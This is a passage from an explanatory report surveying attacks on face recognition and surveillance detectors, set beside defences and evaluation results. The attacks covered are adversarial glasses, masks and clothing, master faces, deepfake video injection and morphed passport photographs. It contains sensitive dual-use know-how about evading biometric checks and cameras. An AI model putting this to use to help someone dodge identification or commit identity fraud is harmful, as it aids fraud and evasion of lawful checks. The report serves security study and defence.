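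The higher figure for FaceNet is unexpected, because attacks usually get weaker when they transfer to another model. In a digital comparison in the same paper, pasting a stranger's forehead onto a photograph fooled FaceNet in 68% of cases and ArcFace in only 6%, so FaceNet seems to cope badly with any change to the forehead. The physical test didn't include a plain patch, so it can't show how much the design itself contributed. The rates are per frame. If ArcFace misidentifies a person in 65% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it does so in all of 20 frames is about 0.02%. Correlation between frames would raise that chance, but a system that needs to identify the person correctly in only one frame is much harder to evade than the headline rate suggests.

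*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested patterns on an unnamed commercial face recognition camera without any knowledge of its software. The researchers prepared the patterns on three open networks and displayed them on a phone, which five volunteers held near their mouths. With 25 patterns and five trials of each, the more successful version prevented correct identification in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for older patterns displayed in the same way. The camera still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, so covering the mouth does not by itself explain the result. The test shows that a worn or held pattern prepared on other networks can also fool a commercial product, but five volunteers and one camera are too few to show how often.

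### Masks, face paint, light and 3D surfaces

A face mask has a larger printable area than glasses, and it attracts less attention since the Covid-19 pandemic. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition, describes a fabric mask with a universal pattern, which works for many wearers. The method optimises the pattern using a digital simulation of how the fabric sits on a face. According to Kaznacheev and colleagues, the mask lowered average similarity in ArcFace, an open model, by 0.554 on a set of celebrity photographs, and cut the recognition rate to 3.34% in a test with security cameras.

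Attackers can now design such patterns with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a blend of the attacker's face and the target's. It then adjusts the diffusion model's internal representation of the patch, rather than the patch's pixels, to move it away from the attacker's features and towards the target's. In tests on 500 pairs of faces from each of two collections, impersonation with the resulting masks succeeded in 93% to 98% of attempts against three open networks, after an average of 11 to 54 queries.

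In these digital tests, software drew the mask onto photographs, and nobody wore one. The attacker did not know the weights but received each network's full embedding, which is far more than a phone or a police camera reveals. Success rates were much lower on commercial services. Patches prepared on one open network succeeded in 3.5% of attempts on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and none on Aliyun. Preparing them on three networks raised the rates to 75.5%, 19.5% and 5.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Face++ may resemble the open networks they used. If so, success against one commercial matcher is a poor predictor of success against others.

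In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for simple make-up patterns, such as stripes and chevrons, that anyone could paint on to avoid recognition. They describe an earlier attack that used lipstick to impersonate a chosen person, but it required photographs of both the wearer and the target, and a new calculation for each wearer. They optimised their own patterns on a few open networks and tested them on ten, including some they had not used in the design.

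In simulation, with faces painted by an image generator, the best pattern cut average recognition accuracy to 26%. The researchers then photographed 20 volunteers with and without face paint, taking 1,120 pictures in all. With the same pattern, average accuracy was 80%, compared with 95% for a random painted pattern and 99.5% for bare faces, so the design mattered. One version of FaceNet fell to 49%, but the larger networks and those built on the newer transformer design stayed above 90%.

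Several volunteers also found that Face ID, the face check on Apple's phones, would not unlock their phones while they were painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They suspect that the phone uses a strict threshold. If so, a modest fall in similarity would lock out the owner but would not let anyone else in.

Attacks that use light leave nothing on the face for a guard to find afterwards. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe one method that projects a pattern onto the attacker's face, but it needs a dedicated projector and controlled lighting. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image into the audience's view. In the camera's view, a reflection from a display appears over the attacker's face, and the attacker can change it during the check. The researchers built the device from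 consumer electronics. They report that it had high success on five open models and got past software designed to detect fake faces. The attacker has to place reflective material between the camera and the face, which is easier at an unattended terminal than in a street.

The strongest evidence that commercial products can be fooled comes from 3D-printed surfaces that fit over part of the face and whose shape and colouring are computed. *Face De-Identification* reports physical tests in which such surfaces got past two phone systems, two access-control systems and four commercial services for detecting fake faces. The makers of these products had not given the attackers their models, so surfaces designed using other models had to work on these products too. The number of products fooled does not show how many attempts each one took, so it is not a success rate. When Wang and colleagues tested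 AT3D, a method of this type, digitally on three open networks, it achieved impersonation in 41% to 64% of cases. The method requires specialised printing and a precise fit.

### Faces that match many people

A "master face" is a generated face that matches many people, so the attacker needs no photograph of the victim. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf searched for such faces by generating candidates, counting how many people each one matched and making variations of the best ones. They set the match threshold either to accept about one stranger in 1,000 or to the model's recommended value. In some cases a single face matched more than 20% of the people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, and nine faces together matched 40% to 60%.

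Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, proposed that master faces come from regions of the embedding space where many people's embeddings lie close together. In their simulated presentation attacks, the faces generally still matched several people. A follow-up to the first paper, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), tested six models for ordinary photographs and two for 3D scans. In its best 3D case, one face matched more than 32% of the people in a collection.

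Terhörst and colleagues disputed the threat. They tested the master faces published by the two 2021 teams against six newer models and three collections of photographs. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people. An ordinary stranger's photograph would match roughly as many, since they counted a person as matched if any one of several photographs matched. At a much looser threshold, which accepts one stranger in ten, the faces published by Nguyen and colleagues matched only 3% to 9% of photographs.

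Terhörst and colleagues argue that each master face exploited crowded regions peculiar to the model it was optimised on. Newer networks spread people out more evenly. The researchers also calculated the largest share of people one face could match if the matcher were ideal, meaning that no two people match each other. The people who match a master face must then fit around it while staying far enough apart not to match one another. With a fixed threshold, one face could match at most 12.5% of the people who fit on a circle and 7.5% of those who fit on a sphere. The share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added, because the number of people who fit in the whole space grows exponentially, far faster than the number who fit around one face.

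Shmelkin and colleagues had access to the target model and never claimed that their faces would work on another. Terhörst and colleagues tested whether master faces transfer between models, which an attacker without access to the target would depend on, and found almost no transfer. Master faces are therefore a reasonable concern for a product built on an old model that anyone can download, but a weak one for a modern matcher whose weights are secret.

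### Gates, depth sensors and limits on attempts

An officer at an attended gate can ask a traveller to take off a hat or wipe off face paint, and would notice a projector or a sheet of glass. Printed glasses are more likely to get past the officer, particularly the less conspicuous frames that Sharif and colleagues reported in 2019. Avoiding a match does little for an attacker at a gate that compares a traveller with a passport, because a failed match sends the traveller to the officer, so the attacker has to impersonate the passport's owner.

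A depth sensor stops flat images, including a master face on paper or a screen. (The next section covers fake faces, including photographs, silicone masks and deepfakes.) It is less effective against patterned glasses or make-up, because the face underneath is real and has the right shape. Phones that measure depth usually do so with infrared light, and an infrared camera may not detect the colours that a printed pattern depends on. Many access-control systems also use near-infrared cameras, and engineers have assumed that these are harder to fool because their images vary less. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) challenged that assumption with physical attacks designed for near-infrared matchers.

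A limit on attempts works best against unreliable impersonation. At the 16% success rate of the weakest glasses, five independent attempts would give a 58% chance of getting in. Those glasses never worked with the confidence requirement, so more attempts like these would not have helped. A limit also prevents an attacker from refining a pattern by testing it on a phone, especially because the phone shows only whether the face matched.

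Online services are more exposed. Kaznacheev and colleagues list these services' request limits, which for Microsoft's Azure are 20 a minute on the free tier and, by default, ten a second on paid tiers. At those rates, 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours on the free tier or about 17 minutes on a paid one. Withholding scores and embeddings would hinder an attacker more than slowing the service down, because the methods that need the fewest queries rely on them.

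None of these measures does much to stop a wanted person evading a watchlist camera in a street. The camera may have no depth sensor, the person only has to get past it once, and the officer beside it normally looks at a comparison only after an alert. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face, for example with a scarf, is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity than a computed pattern. The pattern is therefore most useful where covering the face is illegal or would attract police attention.

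## Fake faces, injected video and blended passport photographs

Patterned glasses make a neural network misidentify a real face. An impostor can also give the network a picture that it identifies correctly, such as a picture of the victim. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a photograph or a mask. In video injection, false video replaces the camera's signal. A morph, which is a photograph that blends two people's faces, enters the system earlier, when someone applies for a passport. A more accurate matcher does little to stop these attacks, because the picture does resemble the person the system is checking for.

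### How a liveness check works

Liveness detection, which engineers also call presentation attack detection, runs alongside the face comparison, and an impostor has to pass both.

Passive checks analyse an ordinary picture or short video without asking the user to do anything. They look for traces of the paper or screen that appear when a camera films a picture of a face. A screen's grid of pixels can interfere with the grid in the camera's sensor and produce coloured ripples, called moiré. Paper shows dots of ink and reflects light differently from skin. The edge of a tablet or the fingers holding it may also be visible. A neural network trained on genuine and fake examples combines these cues into a score, which the software compares with a threshold.

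Active checks ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. A photograph cannot do this, and a recording works only if the attacker guessed the request in advance. But an attacker wearing a mask can still turn their head, and face-swapping software can copy the attacker's movements in live video. Some products also flash coloured light from the phone's screen and look for a matching reflection on the face.

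Other checks need special hardware. A depth sensor stops flat pictures by measuring the distance to many points on the face, but a mask is shaped like a real face. A near-infrared camera helps because most screens emit almost no infrared light, so a face shown on a tablet doesn't appear in the image. Silicone and paper may also reflect infrared light differently from skin. A bank cannot assume that a customer's laptop has either sensor.

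| Check | Photograph or screen | Realistic mask | Injected video | Morph in a passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive analysis | Often detects it | Sometimes detects it | May find signs of editing, but no traces of paper or a screen | No help |
| Requested movements | Stop a photograph and most recordings | Little help, because the wearer can move | Stop an unsuitable recording, but not a live face swap | No help |
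| Depth sensing | Detects a flat surface | Little help if the shape is right | Helps only if the attacker cannot replace the depth data too | No help |
| Infrared sensing | Detects most screens, and some prints | Detects some materials | Helps only if the attacker cannot replace the infrared data too | No help |

None of these checks detects a morph at a border, because the traveller at the gate is a live person showing their own face.

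### How often liveness software fails

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these products, defines two error rates:

APCER = fakes of one kind that the software accepts ÷ all fakes of that kind

BPCER = genuine faces that the software rejects ÷ all genuine faces

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. The standard requires a separate APCER for each kind of fake, because a good average can hide one kind that nearly always gets through. Either rate means little without the other, because a product that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero but a BPCER of 100%.

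The most informative public comparison is NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks of nine kinds and 21,000 genuine presentations. All the algorithms were passive software working on stored colour images. NIST named only the kinds of attack that several developers could detect well and numbered the rest. The table shows the best result any algorithm achieved on still pictures of impersonation attacks.

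| Kind of fake | Fakes accepted when 1% of genuine faces are rejected | Genuine faces rejected when 1% of fakes are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with hands and frame out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Even the best product would have had to turn away one genuine user in five to stop 99% of the type 4 attacks. Most products did much worse than the table suggests. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small percentage of the algorithms were notably able to detect fakes, and no product was best at detecting every kind. Products that looked for people hiding their identity generally did worse than products that looked for impostors. Against type 4, the best of them missed 62% of fakes when it rejected 1% of genuine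 faces.

Every algorithm made more errors on photographs and screens when the picture excluded the hands and the frame. Some had probably learned to recognise a person holding a tablet, and an attacker can keep their hands and the frame out of the picture by moving the tablet closer to the camera. The perfect score on silicone masks also needs some caution because it comes from only 207 pictures. Even if the pictures were independent, a product that misses 1.4% of masks would have about a 5% chance of detecting all 207.

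Buyers can do better by combining products. In the test, adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single product against every kind of impersonation attack. Many algorithms also made fewer errors on video than on a single picture. But the test is now three years old, and it did not cover active checks, special sensors or injected video.

### Video that bypasses the camera

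An attacker who controls the phone or computer can insert false video in the device, in the app or on the way to the server. The video is often a deepfake, in which a neural network generates a face or replaces one person's face with another's. Filip Stiglic of Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, points out in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* that an attacker can also inject genuine footage of someone who did not know they were being filmed. A deepfake detector would not flag this footage.

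Passive liveness software loses its best cues in an injection attack. The fake video was not filmed from a screen, so it shows no moiré or tablet frame. The software may still find flaws in a poor deepfake, but a product's score against photographs and masks does not measure how well it detects deepfakes.

Injection also makes fraud easier to repeat, because software can send one false video after another, whereas someone has to wear a mask or hold up a tablet for each presentation attack. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium says that injection is probably slightly harder at first but can be scaled up in a way that presentation attacks cannot. He adds that most injection attacks target Android devices, although Apple's are vulnerable too. Ingenium sells testing, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but his argument about scale does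 not depend on the company's figures.

### Frauds and demonstrations

In March 2021 Chinese state media reported that Shanghai prosecutors had brought a case against two people for issuing false tax invoices. The pair had bought high-resolution portraits and personal details, then animated the faces to nod, blink and open their mouths. They used altered phones to send these videos to a government identity check in place of the camera's picture. The invoices had a face value of about 500 million yuan, or 76 million dollars, which is not the amount stolen. Asking users to perform movements offered little protection here because the pair had prepared videos of the usual ones.

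Hong Kong police described a similar fraud against lenders and banks in early 2024. Suspects used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and register 54 bank accounts. Deepfakes fooled face recognition programs at least 20 times, according to the police, but this count doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Criminals also collect face videos and identity documents directly from victims. In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described phone malware, aimed mainly at people in Thailand, that posed as a government app and asked victims to photograph their identity documents and record a video of their faces. Group-IB concluded that the criminals made deepfakes from the videos and used their own devices to enter the victims' bank accounts. It also reported that Thai police had confirmed that criminals used stolen face scans against banks' checks. The malware did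 not take the face data that a phone stores for unlocking, which the criminals did not need because the banks were checking video.

Face log-in on computers has had related weaknesses. In 2021 Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk showed that Windows Hello, Microsoft's log-in system, would accept an infrared picture of the owner from a device posing as an external camera. Infrared sensing stops someone from holding up a face on a tablet to a real camera, but it did not help here because the system accepted input from any camera plugged in. Microsoft released a fix that July. In August 2025 Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald, of the German security company ERNW, showed that someone with administrator rights on a Windows computer could put their own face data in another user's stored record and log in as that user. No liveness check would have stopped this, because the attacker's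 real face was in front of the camera.

The best-known deepfake fraud, a 25-million-dollar case in Hong Kong, is weaker evidence about face recognition because the fraudsters deceived an employee on a video call and did not have to pass a face check. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta calls the fraud a turning point for the industry.

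Nobody has a reliable count of injection attacks. Several articles cite a 2026 market report by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, a consultancy that sells its research to the industry. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* gives the report's forecast as more than 300 million attacks in 2028, after growth of just over 57% a year. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites the same report for a total of more than 4 billion by 2028. The second figure cannot simply be a running total of the first, because at that growth rate 300 million attacks in 2028 and all those in earlier years would add up to about 830 million.

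### Checking the camera and the device

The most direct defence is a camera that holds a secret key and uses it to attach a cryptographic signature to each picture. The server then checks the signature. Video from another source lacks a valid signature, and changing a signed picture makes its signature invalid. The camera will still sign pictures of a mask or a screen, so the bank needs liveness detection as well. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics told Biometric Update that signing in the camera's built-in software is technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon. Many ordinary webcams and phone cameras do not sign their pictures.

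Without signatures, a bank has to look for signs of tampering. Its app can check whether it is running on a real phone, whether someone has modified the operating system, and whether the video comes from the built-in camera. It can also compare the video with readings from the phone's motion sensors, because a hand-held phone shakes slightly and the video should shift at the same moments. These checks run on equipment the attacker controls, so the attacker may be able to falsify the results. Innovatrics therefore combines the results on its server, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

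In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider notes that an app can usually check more about a device than a web page can. A bank that allows both should expect attackers to choose the web page. He also cites warning signs that FinCEN, the American financial-crime agency, published in November 2024. They include the use of a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, and a device or location that does not match the identity document. Haider, who works for an identity-checking company, recommends low limits on new accounts, which reduce what a fraudster gains even if every check fails.

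Europe's standard for testing these defences is still provisional. The European standards committee (CEN) approved the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 in October 2024 for an initial three years. According to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), its members must consider after two years whether to make it a full European Standard, so the review is due in late 2026. The specification does not cover presentation attacks, which fall under the ISO/IEC 30107 series, so a product needs to pass both kinds of test.

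Laboratories weight each injection attack by factors such as the time and expertise it requires. A product tested at the "High" level has to withstand more demanding attacks than one tested at "Substantial". In a test at the High level, Innovatrics' software for Apple devices stopped every attack and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. That result covers the attacks the laboratory tried on that version. It is weaker evidence about new methods, because an attacker needs only one that the laboratory did not try.

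The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, is less advanced. ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed. iBeta expects publication in 2027, while Allgrove estimated in February 2026 that a mature standard was almost two years away. A separate project on testing deepfake detectors, ISO/IEC 26655, has just begun, according to ISO's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*.

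European rules may make testing compulsory for many companies before then. The identity company Veridas says that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, requires testing against CEN/TS 18099, and that banks must comply with new anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027. Veridas sells a certified product, so it benefits if banks believe they need one by that date.

### Two people in one photograph

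Signed cameras and device checks protect the live picture, but a border gate compares that picture with the photograph in a passport. In many countries, applicants supply this photograph themselves. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) describes how a criminal can exploit this by having an accomplice apply for a passport with a morph, a photograph that blends both their faces. If the passport office accepts the morph, it issues a genuine passport that either of them can use.

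The geometry of embeddings explains why this works. Take two strangers whose embeddings, a and b, each have length 1 and are at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0. The midpoint between them is m = (a + b) ÷ 2, and its length is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. Its similarity to the first person is:

cos(m, a) = (a·a + b·a) ÷ (2 × |m|) = (1 + 0) ÷ (2 × 0.71) = 0.71

The midpoint is equally similar to the second person. With a match threshold of 0.40, a system accepts the midpoint as either person, although it would never accept one of them as the other. Unequal blends also work. If the first person contributes a share w and the second 1 − w, both score above 0.40 when w is between about 0.31 and 0.69.

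At a gate, the system compares the morph with a new photograph of the traveller, which never perfectly matches the one used to make the morph. Suppose those two photographs score 0.70 against each other, and the difference has nothing to do with the other person's features. The new photograph then scores about 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.49 against the morph, which passes a threshold of 0.40. A stricter threshold of 0.60 helps, because it would reject the morph and still accept an honest traveller who scores 0.70. But ageing, injury and poor picture quality also lower honest travellers' scores, and Ngan and Grother warn that a reduced score is not proof of a morph.

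This calculation is idealised, because morphing software usually blends pictures, and the embedding of a blended picture does not have to lie halfway between those of the originals. Tests on real morphs still support the general conclusion. NIST's *FATE MORPH* counts a morph as successful only if the system matches it to both people, with a threshold that would accept one stranger in 10,000. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST reported that the most accurate face recognition algorithms were still highly susceptible to morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* summarises her comparison of five leading developers, whose error rates on ordinary photographs had fallen a lot in seven years while their vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all.

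Border officers cannot reliably make up for this. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented a study at the same workshop in which untrained people accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as photographs of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them improved their performance by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Morphs are hardest to spot when the two people are the same sex and similar in age and race, and criminals can choose accomplices accordingly.

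In 2018 German activists from the Peng! collective obtained a genuine passport with a morph, a photograph that blended the face of one of their members with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Slovenia has also reported cases. Ngan and Grother say that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work, and that nobody knows how common morphs are. No victim complains about a successful morph, because both people wanted the passport to work.

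### Detecting a morph and preventing one

Software can look for a morph in the passport photograph alone or compare it with a second picture that officials trust. With only one picture, a detector looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or double edges around the iris and nostrils. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique. Many passport offices scan printed photographs that arrive by post, but most detectors labelled even genuine photographs as morphs after printing and scanning.

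Single-picture detectors have improved a lot since then but still depend on familiar examples. NIST reported in August 2025 that, at the same false alarm rate of 1%, the best now catch up to 100% of morphs from software they were trained on, but well below 40% of those from unfamiliar software. Detectors that also have a trusted picture catch 72% to 90% in the best cases, and their results vary less from one morphing program to another. They usually build on face recognition, so they can check whether the two pictures show the same person and depend less on the flaws a particular program leaves.

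Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose an office handles a million passport renewals, of which 100 contain morphs. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would find 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. This may be why Ngan suggests that agencies first run detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

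An office with a database of earlier applicants can also search it for the new photograph. A morph may bring up two different people, or one person with an unusually low match score. In NIST's tests with one earlier photograph per person, the best method caught 92% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1% when both people in the morph were in the database, and 77% when only the applicant was. At a stricter rate of 0.1%, it caught 74% and 65%, respectively.

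Preventing morphs is more reliable than detecting them. If staff take the photograph at the passport office and send it straight to the database, the applicant has no chance to submit a morph. Applicants then have to travel, but a government can shorten the trip by authorising trained photographers in post offices and town halls. An unattended photo booth is cheaper to run but needs liveness detection, since an applicant could hold up a morph on a tablet. Because a passport can be valid for ten years, morphs already in circulation will remain usable long after an office changes its rules.

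## Evading video surveillance

Unlike a passport gate, which examines one person who has stopped in front of it, a surveillance system must first find people in video. An attacker can try to make it fail at this step.

### From a moving figure to an alert

Surveillance products differ, but a full system works in five stages. A person detector draws a box around every person in a frame. Tracking joins the boxes from successive frames into a path by comparing their positions and often their appearance. Re-identification links paths from different cameras by comparing embeddings of the whole body, which reflect clothing and build. Face recognition compares any visible face with a watchlist. A match sends an alert to an operator, who decides what to do.

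If the detector misses someone in every frame, the tracker has no box to follow, re-identification has no picture to compare and the operator gets no alert. Defeating a later stage achieves less. For example, someone who fools only re-identification still appears on each camera as a new, unnamed person. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the detector. Wei and colleagues' table of the main physical attacks lists nine on person detection and one on re-identification.

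A person who evades a detector still appears in the video, where a guard watching live or a detective reviewing the footage later can see them. A system that searches for faces may also skip body detection. Police live face recognition, for example, starts with a face detector, and a patterned shirt does not alter the face.

### Boards, T-shirts and sweatshirts

A detector is harder to fool than a network that gives a whole picture one label. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) explains that a detector usually proposes hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes for each object, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest. If an attack suppresses the best box, the detector keeps the next best, so the pattern has to lower the scores of all the boxes at once.

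Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, a popular detector whose weights they had. YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, for how likely it is to contain any object, and a class score for each type of object. They looked for the pattern that solves this problem:

minimise O + αN + βV

O is the highest objectness score in the picture, and N and V are the penalties for unprintable colours and roughness. With the pattern pasted digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%. When the pattern was designed to lower the score for "person" instead of the objectness score, YOLOv2 still found 78%. One pattern that targeted both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

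They then filmed people holding a printed version about 40 centimetres square. The pattern seemed to work well when held in the right place, but they gave no success rate for this test. It worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

Cloth is more practical than cardboard for carrying an adversarial pattern, but it folds and distorts the pattern. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed the pattern from the board study on a T-shirt and found that it hid a moving wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. They then filmed people walking in a checkerboard shirt to learn how the fabric deforms, and added those deformations to the conditions that the optimisation averages over. The resulting shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%. A shirt optimised without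 the fabric deformations hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 37% of frames.

These rates come from 24 videos of two or three people walking together, one of them in the shirt. The attack worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre, but success fell sharply at 30 degrees. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly, and many surveillance cameras film from further away than that. A seated wearer, whose posture hid part of the shirt, evaded YOLOv2 in 32% of frames.

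*Making an Invisibility Cloak* tested sweatshirts and other printed tops on one person at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Across 360 photographs, including some without a pattern, the best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors. A similar poster worked poorly when held upside down, so the effect did not come merely from covering part of the body. Unlike Xu and colleagues, this team found that simulating crumpled fabric made the pattern less effective, probably because it made the optimisation harder.

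The printed clothes in *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) hid people from the YOLOv2 detector in up to 100% of cases when they stood still, but only 77% when they moved.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off. People stand out because their bodies are usually warmer than their surroundings. Printed colours barely show, so an attacker has to change the heat pattern, either by adding heat sources or by using materials that trap heat or radiate less of it.

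The first physical attack on thermal person detectors used a board of small light bulbs, according to *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022). That paper replaced the board with clothes containing aerogel, a very light insulator, arranged in a pattern like a QR code, which hid the wearer from several angles. Metal films, which emit little infrared, are a cheaper option, but their surface shape affects how well they work. Clothing's appearance to a thermal camera also varies with the time of day and the place, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* includes that variation in its simulation.

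Clothing can often hide people from systems that combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one, even though a pattern made for one camera has little effect on the other. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, attacked both cameras at once with a shirt and trousers on which each small square is either printed fabric or metal film. An earlier design had laid film over the print, which dimmed the colours. Five volunteers were filmed in 116 videos, from all sides and at 2 to 15 metres. The clothes hid the wearer in 74% to 79% of frames from three detectors that combine the two pictures, and in 61% to 64% from two separate YOLOv11 networks, one for each camera.

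Part of that success comes from how the researchers counted misses. They treated a person as hidden unless a box with a score of at least 0.6 had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the person's true outline box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A confident box around only the wearer's legs could therefore count as a miss, although a guard could still see from it that someone was there. By the same measure, the detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9% to 20% of frames.

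### What newer detectors change

YOLOv2 is now old, and evidence about its successors is mixed. Zhu and colleagues' clothes fooled YOLOv11 when the researchers had its weights. In digital tests, patterns designed using any single other detector fooled YOLOv11 at most 1% of the time. A pattern designed using several detectors at once fooled it 96% of the time, but YOLOv11 was one of them, so this result is weak evidence of how well an attacker would do without knowing which detector a building uses. The same pattern fooled detectors not used in its design in 76% to 99% of digital cases.

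Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They designed a printed shirt, trousers and hat using YOLOv3 alone. In real video, the outfit hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 86% of frames, from the newer YOLOv8 in 84% and from the transformer-based Deformable DETR in 63%. Their criterion was also stricter, because even a box with a score of 0.3 and a small overlap counted as a detection. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but fooling separate visible and thermal networks together is probably harder than fooling one network.

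Newer designs also work more consistently across viewing angles. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports success above 90% at most angles around the wearer. In the same test, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, and a 2023 design's success varied widely as the wearer turned.

Xu, Zhu, Zhou and their colleagues all recorded their own video and ran it through publicly available detectors. Their tests show a weakness in the kind of network a surveillance product may contain, but the product's maker can retrain the network, lower its detection threshold or add other checks.

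### Why a pattern that hides one frame can fail over a walk

A walking person swings their arms, turns, and passes under cameras at different heights, which folds or hides parts of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by counting how many of their video clips contained no detections. Their results for real clothing, tested on YOLOv3, also show what happened when they left out parts of the method.

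| Version of the outfit | Frames in which the wearer was hidden | Clips with no detection at all |
|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the patterned hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Optimised for single frames instead of a whole walk | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without a physical simulation of the cloth | 56.6% | 2.1% |

A pattern designed frame by frame hid its wearer most of the time but almost never for a whole clip. The full method gives extra weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident, because those are the most likely to reveal the wearer. The hat matters, probably because the head is a strong cue that a person is present. These results also support Xu and colleagues' view that modelling the fabric helps, provided the model is realistic.

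Even the best outfit failed in about 60% of clips, and a building or street may have several cameras. If a wearer has a 39.6% chance of passing each camera unseen, and the results are independent, the chance of passing three unseen is about 6%. In practice, an outfit that works against one camera is likely to work against another with a similar view, but it may fail against one placed to the side or much higher up.

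Tracking lets a surveillance system follow a person it detects in only some frames. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and a person walks through its view for 20 seconds. An outfit that hides them in 86% of frames still leaves about 28 detections. If those are spread evenly, they come about 0.7 seconds apart, and a tracker that keeps a lost path for two seconds can join them into a single path. The attacker does better if the detections come in one short burst, because the tracker then drops the path and the system records only a brief appearance.

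Lowering the score for "person" may not be enough to prevent this. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs clothing to evade drones, notes that a detector may still draw an accurate box around the wearer and so reveal that something is there. A striking outfit can also make re-identification easier, because once one camera has detected the wearer, the system can look for the same clothes on the others. It may also use body shape and gait, which *Face De-Identification* notes can help recognition in video.

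### Police watchlist cameras

To evade live face recognition, a wanted person only has to keep one score below the alert threshold while walking past the camera. The police choose the threshold, the watchlist and the photograph of each person on it. Someone whose custody photograph is old or blurred already scores lower and needs less of a disguise. A longer watchlist also helps wanted people indirectly, because it gives the police a reason to raise the threshold.

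A missed alert leaves no record, so to measure how many wanted people get through, an evaluator has to put volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, have the volunteers walk past the camera at known times and count the alerts. To test a disguise, the same volunteers must walk past with and without it. If 90 of 100 set off an alert with a bare face and 60 do so in disguise, the disguise accounts for about 30 of the 40 misses among disguised volunteers.

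Ordinary police deployments cannot supply these numbers. When British Transport Police got no correct alerts at London stations, either nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed those who did.

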